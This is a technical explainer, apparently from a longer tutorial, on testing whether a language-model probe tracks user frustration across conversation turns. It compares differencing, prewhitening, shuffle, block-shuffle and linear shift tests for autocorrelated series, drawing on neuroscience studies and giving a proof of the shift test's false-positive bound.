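A cluster bootstrap also does not remove a shared driver, because it protects against chance alignments in a few conversations but not against a climb common to all of them. In the earlier example, the score and the rating both climbed with turn number but were otherwise unrelated, and they correlated at about 0.87 in a typical conversation. Nearly every bootstrap sample would show a strong positive correlation, so the p-value would be tiny.

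### Differencing and detrending

The simplest way to remove slow change is *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change since the previous turn, $x_t - x_{t-1}$. This turns a random walk into independent steps and a steady climb into a constant. The researcher then tests whether the probe score tends to rise on the turns when frustration rises.

Differencing does not always remove autocorrelation. In Schessl's data, it lowered the autocorrelation of the strongest running-total measure from 0.93 to 0.12, but the average across the running-total measures was still 0.438 after differencing. Differencing can also create autocorrelation when the original values are independent, because one unusually high value produces a rise followed by a fall. Neighbouring differences then correlate at −0.5.

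A bigger drawback is that differencing can hide real tracking. Suppose a user's true frustration has variance 1 and autocorrelation 0.95, and that the probe and the raters each measure it with independent noise of variance 0.5. Over the long run, the scores and ratings correlate at 0.67. Turn-to-turn changes in true frustration have a variance of only 0.1, while those in each noise series have a variance of 1. The differenced series therefore correlate at $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, which a test over 200 turns would usually miss. Keeping the original series and correcting the sample size leaves about 22 effective turns, and a correlation of 0.67 then gives a test statistic of about 3.5.

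*Detrending* subtracts a best-fitting straight line from each series. This works if the slow change is a straight line and what remains is autocorrelated only over short lags. But a random walk wanders around any line fitted to it, and over 200 turns the detrended values still have an autocorrelation of about 0.95. If frustration climbs steadily and the probe follows it, detrending also removes most of the evidence for tracking.

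### Prewhitening

*Prewhitening* removes autocorrelation from each series. The researcher fits a model that predicts each value from earlier values in the same series, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what remains. The name comes from *white noise*, a series with no autocorrelation.

Christova, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *True associations between resting fMRI time series based on innovations*, prewhitened brain-scan series of 200 values each. They first differenced every series to get $z_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, but significant autocorrelation remained, especially at the first few lags. They then fitted models of the form

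$$z_t = C + \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p z_{t-p} + a_t - \theta_1 a_{t-1}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, the $\phi$ terms capture dependence on past values, and the $\theta$ term captures dependence on the previous random shock. The shock $a_t$ is the part of the new value that the past does not predict. After each fit, they checked the estimated shocks for remaining autocorrelation and revised the model if they found any. They needed 15 coefficients on past values ($p = 15$), in addition to the differencing and the shock term. They then correlated the shocks from different places in the brain, at the same moment and at delays of up to 20 seconds.

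A correlation between the shocks shows whether sudden changes in the score and in the ratings coincide. Christova and colleagues call it the true correlation between the two series, but that is too strong, because prewhitening weakens slow fluctuations and amplifies fast ones. Afyouni and colleagues object that studies of the resting brain are mostly about the slow ones. Slow change also matters when a user gradually loses patience. The probe could follow that gradual change well and still show no correlation between the shocks.

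Prewhitening also fails to prevent false positives when the model is wrong. Harris fitted a first-order autoregressive model to each simulated neuron and each behavioural variable, then applied the F-test to the residuals. Slow trends remained in the neurons' residuals, and the F-test still gave too many false positives, though there were fewer for the block variable than for the continuous one.

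An autoregressive model assumes that a series is linear, meaning a steady stream of independent shocks passed through a fixed filter. Harris's neurons instead mostly stayed level and occasionally took a smooth step lasting a few tens of trials. A neuron whose rate rises by 1 over 40 trials rises by about 0.025 on each trial. A first-order model with one fixed coefficient cannot predict this run of small rises, so the residuals stay positive for most of the step. Two unrelated series with overlapping steps will then have overlapping runs of residuals, and the F-test treats each trial in the run as separate evidence. The block variable jumps within a single trial, so prewhitening turns each switch into one isolated spike. These spikes distort the test less, although the evidence still comes from only a few switches.

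The model also fails after a dropout, when an electrode loses a neuron halfway through a session and the recorded activity falls to zero and stays there. A fixed filter with steady noise can't produce a series that fluctuates for 100 trials and is then exactly constant. The fitted model is a compromise between the two halves, so the average and spread of the residuals can still differ between them. Sparse-autoencoder features could easily cause the same problem. For example, a feature for a particular operating system might be zero for 100 turns, then active for the next 100 after the user changes computers.

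Harris recommends testing any prewhitening method on synthetic data with no real association and counting the false positives. The synthetic series should have the same steps and dropouts as the real ones, because a method that works on filtered noise may fail on other kinds of data. Incomplete prewhitening may still be useful before a test that tolerates autocorrelation, such as one based on time shifts.

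### Adding past activity as a predictor

A related approach keeps the original series and puts the unit's own past into the regression. For the frustration probe, the model would be

$$x_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_t + \gamma_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \gamma_p x_{t-p} + \text{error},$$

where $x_t$ is the score and $y_t$ the rating. The researcher tests whether $\beta_1$ is zero, meaning that the current rating adds nothing once the model has used the recent scores. The test is sound if those scores account for all of the autocorrelation in the errors.

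Two groups of neuroscientists tested this method in searches for neurons that track *action values*, the rewards an animal expects from each available action, and got opposite results. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, simulated neurons with no link to behaviour and compared their activity with action values estimated from real rats' choices. An ordinary regression classified more than 10% of the neurons as tracking an action value, when 5% should have passed by chance. Adding past activity to the regression reduced the rate to chance level. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, however, found that the method still misclassified both simulated random-walk neurons and real neurons recorded in unrelated experiments.

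Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the neurons were simulated. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, the firing rate followed a first-order process with a coefficient of 0.8, so only about a tenth of any disturbance remained after ten trials. A few past trials can account for most of such a short-lived dependence. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulation, firing rates followed a random walk, starting at 2.5 spikes per trial and typically moving by 0.1 from one trial to the next. The spike count on a single trial varies around the underlying rate by about 1.6, so the model would need dozens of earlier trials to estimate the current rate well. The slow drift it misses stays in the errors.

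Shin and colleagues chose their coefficient so that the simulated neurons matched the real ones in average firing rate and in dependence on the previous trial. Two series can match on both measures and still differ greatly over 50 trials, the timescale that matters for a slowly changing action value. If a probe score fluctuates sharply around a slowly changing level, its last few readings are a poor guide to that level, as with spike counts.

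Controlling for past activity can also hide a real effect. If a user's frustration stays at 8 for thirty turns, the earlier probe scores already reflect it, so the current rating may add almost nothing to the prediction even when the probe tracks frustration closely.

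## Building a null distribution by shuffling, and what shuffling destroys

Most corrections for autocorrelation need a good estimate of it. A *randomisation test* instead builds the null distribution by rearranging the data many times. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) recounts the experiment R. A. Fisher used to describe the idea in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so someone guessing would get them all right with probability 1/70, the p-value for a perfect score.

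The equivalent test for the frustration probe is to shuffle the 200 ratings many times and count how often the scores match a shuffled order as well as they match the real one. Fisher's test was valid because he had randomised the cups, but nobody randomised the user's moods, so shuffling the ratings may give the wrong null distribution.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a statistic, such as the absolute correlation over 200 turns, and compute it from the real data.
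2. Make $B$ surrogates, for example by putting the ratings in $B$ random orders.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each surrogate. If the real ratings helped to train the probe, train a new probe on each surrogate.
4. Count the surrogates whose statistic is at least as large as the real one, and call this number $b$.
5. Compute
$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

The added 1s count the real data as one more arrangement. If the null hypothesis is true and the surrogates are good, the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$, so it ranks first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

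Many researchers use $b/B$ instead, which is too small. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 20 surrogates, a nominal 5% test based on $b/B$ gives false positives 9.5% of the time. The error is more harmful when there are many tests. If none of 30,000 genes has a real effect and each gets 1,000 shuffles, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. With the same number of shuffles and no real effects, about 16 of the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder would also have a p-value of zero.

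The number of surrogates limits how small a p-value can be. With 20 surrogates, it cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, so the result can be significant at the 5% level only if no surrogate reaches it. Researchers sometimes stop at 20 because each surrogate can take a lot of computation. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), for instance, reran its whole analysis, including training a new network, on 20 shuffles for each dataset and model. With 200 surrogates, the limit is about 0.005. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a paper on content-moderation models, says that a p-value at this limit means only that no shuffle reached the observed result.

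### Repeating every choice

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each layer, tries delays of 0 to 10 turns between score and rating, and reports the best combination. Even with unrelated data, the best of many results will look good. Comparing that result with surrogates accounts for this only if the researcher repeats the whole search on each surrogate and keeps its best result.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether an answer to a medical question was correct. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer scored up to 0.622. The paper reports the best layer for its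 real probes too, so 0.622 is a fairer baseline for them than 0.488.

A probe needs retraining on each shuffle if it was trained on the data being tested, because its scores already fit the real labels and shuffled labels will never match them as well. The frustration probe's weights came from other text, so shuffling the new ratings is enough. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) makes no claims about significance because its analysis shuffled labels without retraining the probes and had no separate data for choosing the layer. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trained a new classifier on each of 1,000 shuffles and, where the original analysis had tuned the classifier's settings, retuned them each time.

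The rule for reading results across layers also affects the false-positive rate. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed the 48 blocks of a protein-structure model to find where information about which parts of a protein line a binding pocket first appears. A natural rule is to take the first block where the probe beats its 5% threshold for three blocks in a row. But neighbouring blocks have similar activity, so a lucky score at one block tends to continue at the next. The three-block rule found a signal in 12–17% of shuffled datasets, while a five-block rule did so in 4–7%. Measuring these rates required the same shuffled labels at every block, because a fresh shuffle for each block would have made lucky runs much rarer and hidden the problem.

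### Thousands of units

The same approach works for a search over many features. For each surrogate, the researcher correlates the shuffled ratings with all 16,384 features and keeps only the largest absolute correlation. A feature is significant if its real absolute correlation exceeds 95% of these maxima. If the surrogates are valid and no feature is related to the ratings, the chance that even one passes is at most 5%. *Unread or Unenforced?* uses this method to correct for picking the best of 64 probe results.

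Taking the maximum needs far fewer surrogates than the Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value of about 0.000003 for each feature and therefore more than 327,000 surrogates. It is also less strict when many features are near-duplicates, because they tend to produce their largest chance correlations on the same surrogates. However, when the surrogates are slow, slow features produce larger chance correlations than fast ones and so set the threshold. A fast feature that really tracks frustration may then fall below it. To prevent this, the researcher can divide each feature's correlations by the standard deviation of its own surrogate correlations before taking the maximum.

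Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient because it lets, say, 5% of the reported features be false on average. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the first $k$ features. The lenient control suits a survey in which a few wrong entries do little harm, but a claim about one particular feature needs the stricter control.

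The procedure also needs precise p-values. With 999 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure reports no features unless at least 328 of the 16,384 reach that value. Ten features that track frustration perfectly would go unreported. The 5% is an average over repeats of the experiment, and false positives among slow features come in groups, so most of the features reported from any one conversation could be false positives.

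### Exchangeability

A shuffle is valid if the shuffled series is *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of its values is equally likely:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = P(y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, y_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi.$$

A series is exchangeable if scrambling its order leaves its statistics unchanged, as with independent draws from one distribution. A slow series is not exchangeable, even if it is stationary, which only means that its statistics stay the same when we slide it along in time. For example, slowly changing frustration ratings are much more likely to run 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 than 3, 2, 4, 2, 3.

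Only one of the two series has to be exchangeable. If the experimenter had set the user's mood by a coin toss at each turn, shuffling the moods would be valid even if the probe score changed slowly.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a permutation test is a test of exchangeability. Shuffling the ratings therefore tests the joint claim that they are unrelated to the scores and come in no particular order. The second part is plainly false for frustration, so a small p-value is little evidence against the first.

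### Shuffling single turns

Shuffling the 200 ratings removes their autocorrelation. The correlations between the scores and the shuffled ratings have a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.071, however slowly either series changed. The ordinary test uses almost the same value, so the shuffle test gives false positives just as often. If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.95, that happens in about two of every three unrelated conversations. With 999 shuffles, the probe's correlation of 0.8 would almost certainly get the smallest possible p-value, 0.001. More shuffles would lower the p-value without making the test any better.

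Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, found the same problem in brain recordings. They reconstructed the changing loudness of speech from the electrical brain activity of 121 people listening to a story, then compared four ways of making surrogates. Shuffling gave by far the narrowest null distribution, because it turned a smooth loudness curve into a jagged one that the smooth reconstruction could hardly match. They argue that this tests whether the brain follows a version of the speech with no temporal structure, which is not a question of interest. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, recorded from hungry and thirsty mice that chose food or water in long runs. They report that tests based on random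 shuffling failed to remove spurious slow correlations.

One remedy is to keep the shuffle but change the test statistic. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) divides the estimated association by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation, in both the real data and every shuffle. The real correlation of 0.8 is then 2.6 standard errors from zero, and the shuffled values spread over roughly ±2, as they should. This gives the right error rate for long stationary series in which dependence fades as observations get further apart. With only 200 turns, though, the researcher must again estimate autocorrelation from a short series.

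### Shuffling blocks and within blocks

A *block shuffle* cuts the ratings into blocks and rearranges them, keeping the order of turns within each block. With ten blocks of 20 turns and an autocorrelation of 0.95, the null distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.24. This is much closer than 0.07 to the true value of 0.31, but it is still too small because each join between blocks breaks the autocorrelation. The false positive rate is roughly one in seven.

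Longer blocks have fewer joins but also fewer possible orders. Four blocks of 50 turns can go in only 24 orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or 0.042. Block shuffling also destroys any trend that lasts longer than a block. If frustration rises through the whole conversation, nearly every rearrangement breaks up the rise, and a probe score that rises for unrelated reasons will match the real ratings better than it matches the surrogates.

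A *within-block shuffle* instead leaves the blocks in place and shuffles the turns inside each one, so the surrogates keep the slow climb and lose the turn-by-turn detail. The surrogate correlations are then centred well above zero. If the real correlation is 0.8 and the surrogates average 0.78, nearly all of the match comes from slow change. The test shows whether the score follows the ratings better than the block averages alone would predict. It does not distinguish between real tracking, a shared driver and chance as explanations for the slow match, and a probe that follows only the gradual loss of patience will fail it.

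Within-block shuffling can also give false positives, because ratings within a 20-turn block still change slowly and so are not exchangeable. Blocks of two or three turns reduce this problem, but they leave only quick changes to test, much like differencing. Neuroscientists have disputed how well the method works on spike counts.

Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups other than blocks of time. *Unread or Unenforced?* shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length, so a probe that reads only length should do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A researcher can likewise shuffle only among turns at similar positions. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled labels within each protein, which kept the number of pocket sites in each one. However, pocket sites can sit next to each other along the protein, where the model's activity may also be similar. Shuffling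 scatters these sites, so the null distribution may be too narrow. The measured error rates of 4–7% cannot rule this out, because they come from the same shuffled data.

Time shifts keep nearly all of a series in its original order, and *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats them as a special case of permutation tests.

### What a shuffled-label probe at chance establishes

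Papers on language models often report that a probe trained on shuffled labels performs at chance, and take this as evidence that the real probe found something meaningful. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), probes classified options as short-term or long-term. Accuracy rose from about 80% at layer 0 to 99.2% at layer 26 with real labels, but stayed near 50% at every layer with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the signal reflects genuine temporal structure.

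The control supports the narrower conclusion that overfitting does not inflate the score. A probe with thousands of weights can fit random labels on its training data, so the test is whether it scores at chance on separate data, as it did here. This result also makes some kinds of leakage unlikely, such as using test labels to choose the probe's inputs. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the text, including word choice, topic and length. A probe that used only vocabulary would therefore show the same drop to chance when the labels were shuffled. The 80% accuracy at layer 0, where the network has done little processing, suggests that much of the result comes from the words themselves. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have better evidence from another experiment, in which the probes still scored above 95% on a second dataset with different vocabulary.

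A shuffled-label control can also miss leakage between similar examples. Suppose a researcher trains a frustration probe on the even-numbered turns of a conversation and tests it on the odd-numbered ones. Neighbouring turns have similar hidden states and similar ratings, so the probe can score well by matching each test turn to its neighbours in the training set. Shuffling the ratings turn by turn removes the similarity between neighbours' ratings, so accuracy falls to chance, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the original result wasn't due to leakage.

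In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied when language models acquire abilities such as matching verbs to their subjects, and used a separate control for each alternative explanation. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 accuracy. A probe on the untrained network measured what could be decoded before training, a probe on the prompt's tokens alone tested for surface cues, and a probe on random numbers tested whether the classifier could fit unrelated inputs.

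### Statistics that ignore order

Some statistics do not change when the data are shuffled in time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, measured how unstable a small language model's predictions were at each token while it solved 300 mathematics problems. The highest instability in each solution predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.657. When they shuffled the instability values within each solution, the AUROC was still exactly 0.657, because a maximum does not depend on order. A randomisation test using this statistic would always give a p-value of 1, since every surrogate ties with the real data.

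Chen and colleagues recognised this and also tested the maximum over the first 50 tokens, which does depend on order. Shuffling lowered the AUROC of this maximum from 0.664 to 0.617, so most of its predictive power came from the overall level of instability in a solution. The drop is weak evidence that timing matters, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.664 (0.545 to 0.769) includes the shuffled value.

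Shuffling the frustration scores within a conversation doesn't change their peak or average. To test whether the peak predicts that a user will give up, a researcher would have to shuffle the outcomes between conversations.

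## Shifting one series in time

Shuffling breaks up a slow series, but shifting the whole series in time keeps its values in order. A *time-shift test* compares the real alignment of two series with many false ones. If the frustration probe tracks the user's mood, its score at turn 120 should match the rating at turn 120 better than the rating at turn 90 or turn 150. Physicists searching for gravitational waves similarly shift one detector's data relative to another's to find out how often noise alone would look like a simultaneous signal.

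### The circular shift

The simplest way to shift a series without losing data is to wrap it around. To shift the ratings by 75 turns, the researcher moves the first 75 ratings to the end. Score 1 is now paired with rating 76, score 125 with rating 200, and score 126 with rating 1. The researcher computes the correlation for every shift from 1 to 199 and gets a p-value in the same way as for shuffles.

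Each shifted series has the same 200 values as the original and keeps 198 of its 199 pairs of neighbours, so its autocorrelation hardly changes. The one new pair joins the end of the conversation to its beginning. If the user starts calm and finishes angry, the shifted ratings suddenly drop from 9 to 1 partway through. A slowly changing score cannot match this drop, so the surrogates fit worse than they should, which makes the real correlation look more significant than it is.

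In the extreme case, the scores and ratings are unrelated but both rise in a straight line. They correlate at 1, and every circular shift lowers the correlation, down to −0.5 for a shift of half the conversation. The p-value is therefore 1/200, the smallest possible.

Harris points out that the circular shift assumes more than stationarity. It also assumes that any history is exactly as likely as the same history wrapped around, which is implausible unless a series tends to end where it began. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts gave far more false positives than the linear shifts described below. Harris gives no separate rate for circular shifts, but lists them among four kinds of method with false positive rates of up to 100%.

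Trimming the series so that its two ends match usually helps. But when Yuan and Shou did this, the circular shift test still gave false positives more than 5% of the time in at least one of their stationary test systems.

*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* proves that a slightly stricter version of the circular test is approximately valid under three conditions. Both series must be stationary, the dependence within each must fade with time, and replacing a short stretch of data must barely change the test statistic. If replacing $\tau$ consecutive values has a negligible effect, the false positive rate is at most

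$$\alpha + 2\beta_x(\tau) + 2\beta_y(\tau),$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $\beta(\tau)$ measures how strongly the parts of a series before and after a gap of $\tau$ steps still depend on each other. This says little about the frustration probe. An autocorrelation of 0.95 takes about 60 turns to fade below 0.05, and replacing 60 turns out of 200 could change the correlation a great deal.

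### Near-duplicates and time reversal

If the ratings change slowly, a small shift, such as one turn, barely changes them, so a probe that tracks frustration will match the shifted ratings almost as well as the real ones. Including these small shifts in the null distribution raises the p-value and can hide a real link.

Some researchers therefore leave out the small shifts, but this can make the test invalid. *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations* (Yuan, 2023) gives an example with two independent, stationary series in which such a test had a false positive rate of 43% at a nominal 5% level. Each series alternated between 0 and 1, with added noise that switched between weak and strong in a cycle of 950 steps. The test used only shifts of 451 to 500 steps in either direction, or about half a cycle. If the stretches of weak noise happened to coincide in the original data,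 every shift misaligned them, so the correlation was highest without a shift. Yuan calls the example highly contrived and doesn't estimate how often real data would cause the same problem.

Reversing one series in time is another way to avoid near-duplicates. In *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans* (2021), Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues recorded most of the 188 head neurons in crawling roundworms and looked for neurons that followed the worm's velocity or body curvature. To make each surrogate, they reversed a neuron's activity in time and then shifted it circularly by a random amount. They made 5,000 surrogates per neuron in their main recording and 500 per neuron in the others. They pooled the surrogate correlations from all neurons in a recording to set a threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for testing both the activity and its rate of change.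 A neuron had to pass this threshold and have an absolute correlation of at least 0.4.

Reversing a series in time leaves its autocorrelation unchanged, because autocorrelation depends on the time between two moments, not their order. But it changes the shape of any signal that rises and falls at different speeds. One well-known pair of neurons in the study becomes active when the worm starts to crawl backward, peaks around the end of that movement and then slowly fades. The surrogates for these neurons build up slowly, which no real neuron of this type does. The surrogates also keep the jump where the two ends of the series meet. In addition, a threshold based on all the neurons pooled together will be too lenient for the slowest ones.

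### The linear shift test

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the jump by giving up some data at the ends. The test works as follows for a conversation of $T$ turns:

1. Choose a maximum shift $N$ and a measure of association $V$, such as the absolute correlation.
2. Take the central segment of the scores, leaving out $N$ turns at each end.
3. Compare this segment with the ratings from the same turns to get $V_0$.
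4. Slide the window on the ratings by every shift $s$ from $-N$ to $N$, keeping the scores fixed, and compute
$$V_s = V\big((x_{N+1},\dots,x_{T-N}),\ (y_{N+1+s},\dots,y_{T-N+s})\big).$$
5. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, for which $V_s \ge V_0$.
6. Report a link at significance level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$.

With 200 turns and $N = 19$, the central segment runs from turn 20 to turn 181. The test compares the segment's scores with the ratings from turns 1–162, then 2–163, and so on up to 39–200. For a 5% test, $\alpha(N+1) = 0.05 \times 20 = 1$, so $m$ must be 1, which means the real alignment must beat all 38 others.

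Every window is an unbroken stretch of real ratings, so there is no artificial jump. If the scores and ratings both climb in a straight line, they correlate at 1 at every shift, so $m$ is 39 and the test finds no significant relationship.

The researcher can use any association measure, including the error of a decoder refitted at each shift. A poor measure can miss a real link but cannot produce extra false positives, provided the researcher chose it without looking at the data being tested.

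### Why the false positive rate is at most α

The test assumes that the ratings are stationary. If they are also independent of the scores, then for any whole number $M$ from 1 to $N+1$,

$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{N+1}.$$

For the proof, imagine that the ratings continue beyond both ends of the conversation, so that $V_s$ exists for every shift.

1. **The sequence of $V_s$ is stationary.** Sliding along a stationary series does not change its distribution, and the scores stay fixed and carry no information about the ratings. No shift is therefore special.
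2. **A small $m$ means that zero is a local maximum.** Call a shift $t$ a local maximum if at most $M$ of the values from $V_{t-N}$ to $V_{t+N}$, including $V_t$ itself, are at least as large as $V_t$. Then $m \le M$ means exactly that shift 0 is a local maximum.
3. **Any $N+1$ consecutive shifts contain at most $M$ local maxima.** Suppose there were $M+1$, and take the one with the lowest value. The others are all at least as high and no more than $N$ steps away, so they fall inside its window. Counting itself, its window then has at least $M+1$ values as large as its own, so it was not a local maximum after all.
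4. **Average over the stretch.** By step 1, every shift has the same probability $P$ of being a local maximum. The expected number in a stretch of $N+1$ shifts is therefore $(N+1)P$. By step 3 this cannot exceed $M$, so $P \le M/(N+1)$.

The proof doesn't depend on how strongly either series is autocorrelated, and it doesn't require the scores to be stationary. It works for any $N$ less than half the length of the conversation.

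### Why not divide by 2N + 1?

Dividing $m$ by the number of shifts, $2N+1$, can give too small a p-value. If every ordering of the values were equally likely, $m/(2N+1)$ would be correct, and with $N = 19$ the real alignment would come first by chance in 1 of 39 conversations, or 2.6%. But zero shift is always in the middle of the window, and in a stationary sequence the middle value can be the largest in its window more often than that.

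Suppose the scores and ratings are unrelated but both repeat every 20 turns, each from a random starting point. $V_s$ also repeats every 20 shifts. If it has one peak per cycle, the peaks nearest to any given peak are 20 shifts away on either side. When a peak falls at zero shift, its neighbors are therefore just outside the window, and $V_s$ is higher at zero than at all 38 other shifts. This happens in 1 of 20 conversations, so the false positive rate is 5%, almost double the reported 2.6%.

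Harris uses similar sequences to show that no bound smaller than $M/(N+1)$ holds for all stationary series. The error from dividing by $2N+1$ is at most twofold, and it disappears as $N$ grows if the segment length stays fixed.

### Results with simulated and real data

Harris applied the linear shift test to the simulated recordings in which the ordinary F-test had found a link every time. The test used $N = 19$, shifting the neural activity in time and refitting the regression at each shift. An approximate version, based on $2N+1$, allowed one shifted segment to do at least as well as the real one.

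| Rule | False positives, block variable | False positives, continuous variable | Real links found, block variable | Real links found, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, $m = 1$ | 2.7% | 2.9% | 100% | 89% |
| Approximate, $m \le 2$ | 4.2% | 5.1% | 100% | 91% |

The conservative rule missed few of the real links that the approximate rule found. Slow drifts cause little trouble partly because the association between two unrelated drifting series often rises or falls steadily as one is shifted relative to the other. About half the shifts then give a higher association than zero shift does, so $m$ is close to 20.

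The test also works for categories. Harris simulated pairs of two-state series, each 300 steps long, in which each series had a 10% chance per step of switching to a random state. In the related pairs, both series also had a 10% chance per step of switching to the same random state. This resembles a feature that is either active or inactive and a yes-or-no label for each turn. The association measure was

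$$V = \log\frac{(0.1+c_{00})(0.1+c_{11})}{(0.1+c_{01})(0.1+c_{10})},$$

where $c_{01}$, for example, counts the steps at which the first series was in state 0 and the second in state 1. The 0.1 prevents division by zero. A standard test for such counts, Fisher's exact test, usually found a link between unrelated series. The linear shift test with $N = 19$ found one in only 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs, and in 869 of 1,000 related pairs.

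Meijer applied a linear shift to the mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices. He fixed a 50-minute window of neural activity in the middle of each session and moved the price window in one-minute steps. With this test, 4.2% of neurons were significantly correlated with the prices, compared with 41.5% when he shuffled the prices, and none remained significant after he corrected for the false discovery rate. He used the share of shifts as the p-value, which is closer to the approximate rule than to the conservative one.

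### The truncated time-shift test

Yuan and Shou developed the same test independently and found Harris's paper only after posting their own. They call it the *truncated time-shift test*. They write $r$ for the maximum shift and $B$ for the count $m$, and report $u = B/(r+1)$. The researcher compares $u$ with the significance level as if it were a p-value, although it can be as large as $(2r+1)/(r+1)$, or almost 2. Their proof applies directly to finite series, whereas Harris's treats the data as part of an infinite stationary sequence.

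They compared the truncated time-shift test with several others on pairs of independent series from eight systems known or expected to be stationary. Some of these systems combined cycles with noise in ways designed to be difficult for the tests. Only the truncated time-shift test kept its false positive rate at or below 5% in all eight. The others, including a block bootstrap and a formula that corrects for autocorrelation, each exceeded 5% in at least one system.

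The guarantee reduces statistical power, and can do so greatly for slow variables. In the earlier example where the probe and the raters both measured true frustration with independent noise, the expected correlation is 0.67 at zero shift and 0.63 at a shift of one turn. With 162 turns, each of the two neighbouring shifts would by chance give a higher correlation than the real alignment about one time in five. If either did, $m$ would be at least 2 and the test would miss a real link. Prewhitening both series first, even incompletely, may sharpen the peak at zero shift.

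A larger $N$ allows a few better neighbours but shortens the central segment. For a 5% test, $N = 39$ allows $m$ to be 2 and leaves 122 of the 200 turns in the segment, while $N = 59$ allows 3 and leaves 82. Values of $N$ from 20 to 38 are a poor choice because they discard more turns than $N = 19$ but still require $m = 1$.

Delays cause a similar problem. If the probe's score lags frustration by two turns, the match is strongest at a shift of two turns, not at zero. The researcher can realign the series by two turns before the test, but only if the delay comes from theory or from other data. Picking the best delay from the same conversation would guarantee a positive result. Yuan tested a variant that instead compares the association at an expected delay with all the other shifts and divides by $2r+1$. This variant's false positive rate reached 30% in another contrived stationary example.

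If the delay could be anything from 0 to 4 turns, Yuan and Shou recommend running five tests with a Bonferroni correction. This found 88% of real links in simulated series of 400 steps. But with the correction, each test needs a maximum shift of at least 99, which would use up nearly all of a 200-turn conversation.

Testing many units one by one is even less practical. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features, $N$ must be at least 327,679, so the sequence would need more than 655,000 steps. The researcher can instead use one measure of association across all features, such as the largest absolute correlation with any of them, and recompute it at each shift. A significant result then shows that the activity as a whole is related to frustration, but not which feature is responsible. Yuan and Shou used a similar approach for bacteria from different parts of one person's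 body, taking the median correlation over all shared species at each shift. They found links between the two palms and between the palms and the tongue.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of shifts. Yuan and Shou asked whether a zebrafish's speed depends on its direction. The test found a link in 10 of 44 fish with linear correlation and in 35 with mutual information, which also detects curved relationships.

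Shifting a series loses no data at the ends if its record is long enough to cover the other series at every shift. Yuan and Shou compared the timing of deglaciations over the past 2 million years with changes in the Earth's orbit. Astronomers can calculate the orbit far into the past and future, so Yuan and Shou could shift it by up to 10 million years in either direction and still use every deglaciation. They found that deglaciations depended on the tilt of the Earth's axis. Similarly, a researcher could read a probe over only part of a very long conversation and shift ratings that cover all of it.

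### Stationarity in language-model data

The proof needs stationarity only in step 1, and only for the shifted series. The frustration ratings are probably not stationary, since few users begin a conversation frustrated. Shifting the probe score instead may not help, because activity in language models can change with token position in every text.

Some departures from stationarity are harmless. In the earlier example of two unrelated series that climb with turn number in every conversation, sliding one of them only adds a constant to its trend. This doesn't change the correlation, so the bound still holds exactly if the noise is stationary. False positive rates were also low in some simulations where the shifted series was not stationary. Harris found a rate of 1.9% when shifting the block variable, which always started with the same kind of block, and Yuan and Shou found low rates for random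 walks.

The danger is greatest when both series change abruptly at the same fixed position. Suppose the researcher scripts the user's side so that the installer crashes at turn 100 in every conversation. The probe's score jumps because the probe responds to the technical vocabulary of the crash message, and the ratings jump because the user is now angry. The two histories are still independent across repeats in Harris's sense, because both jumps happen every time. But the jumps line up only at zero shift. If they are much larger than the turn-to-turn noise, $m$ will be 1 in nearly every conversation, and a nominal 5% test will have a false positive rate close to 100%.

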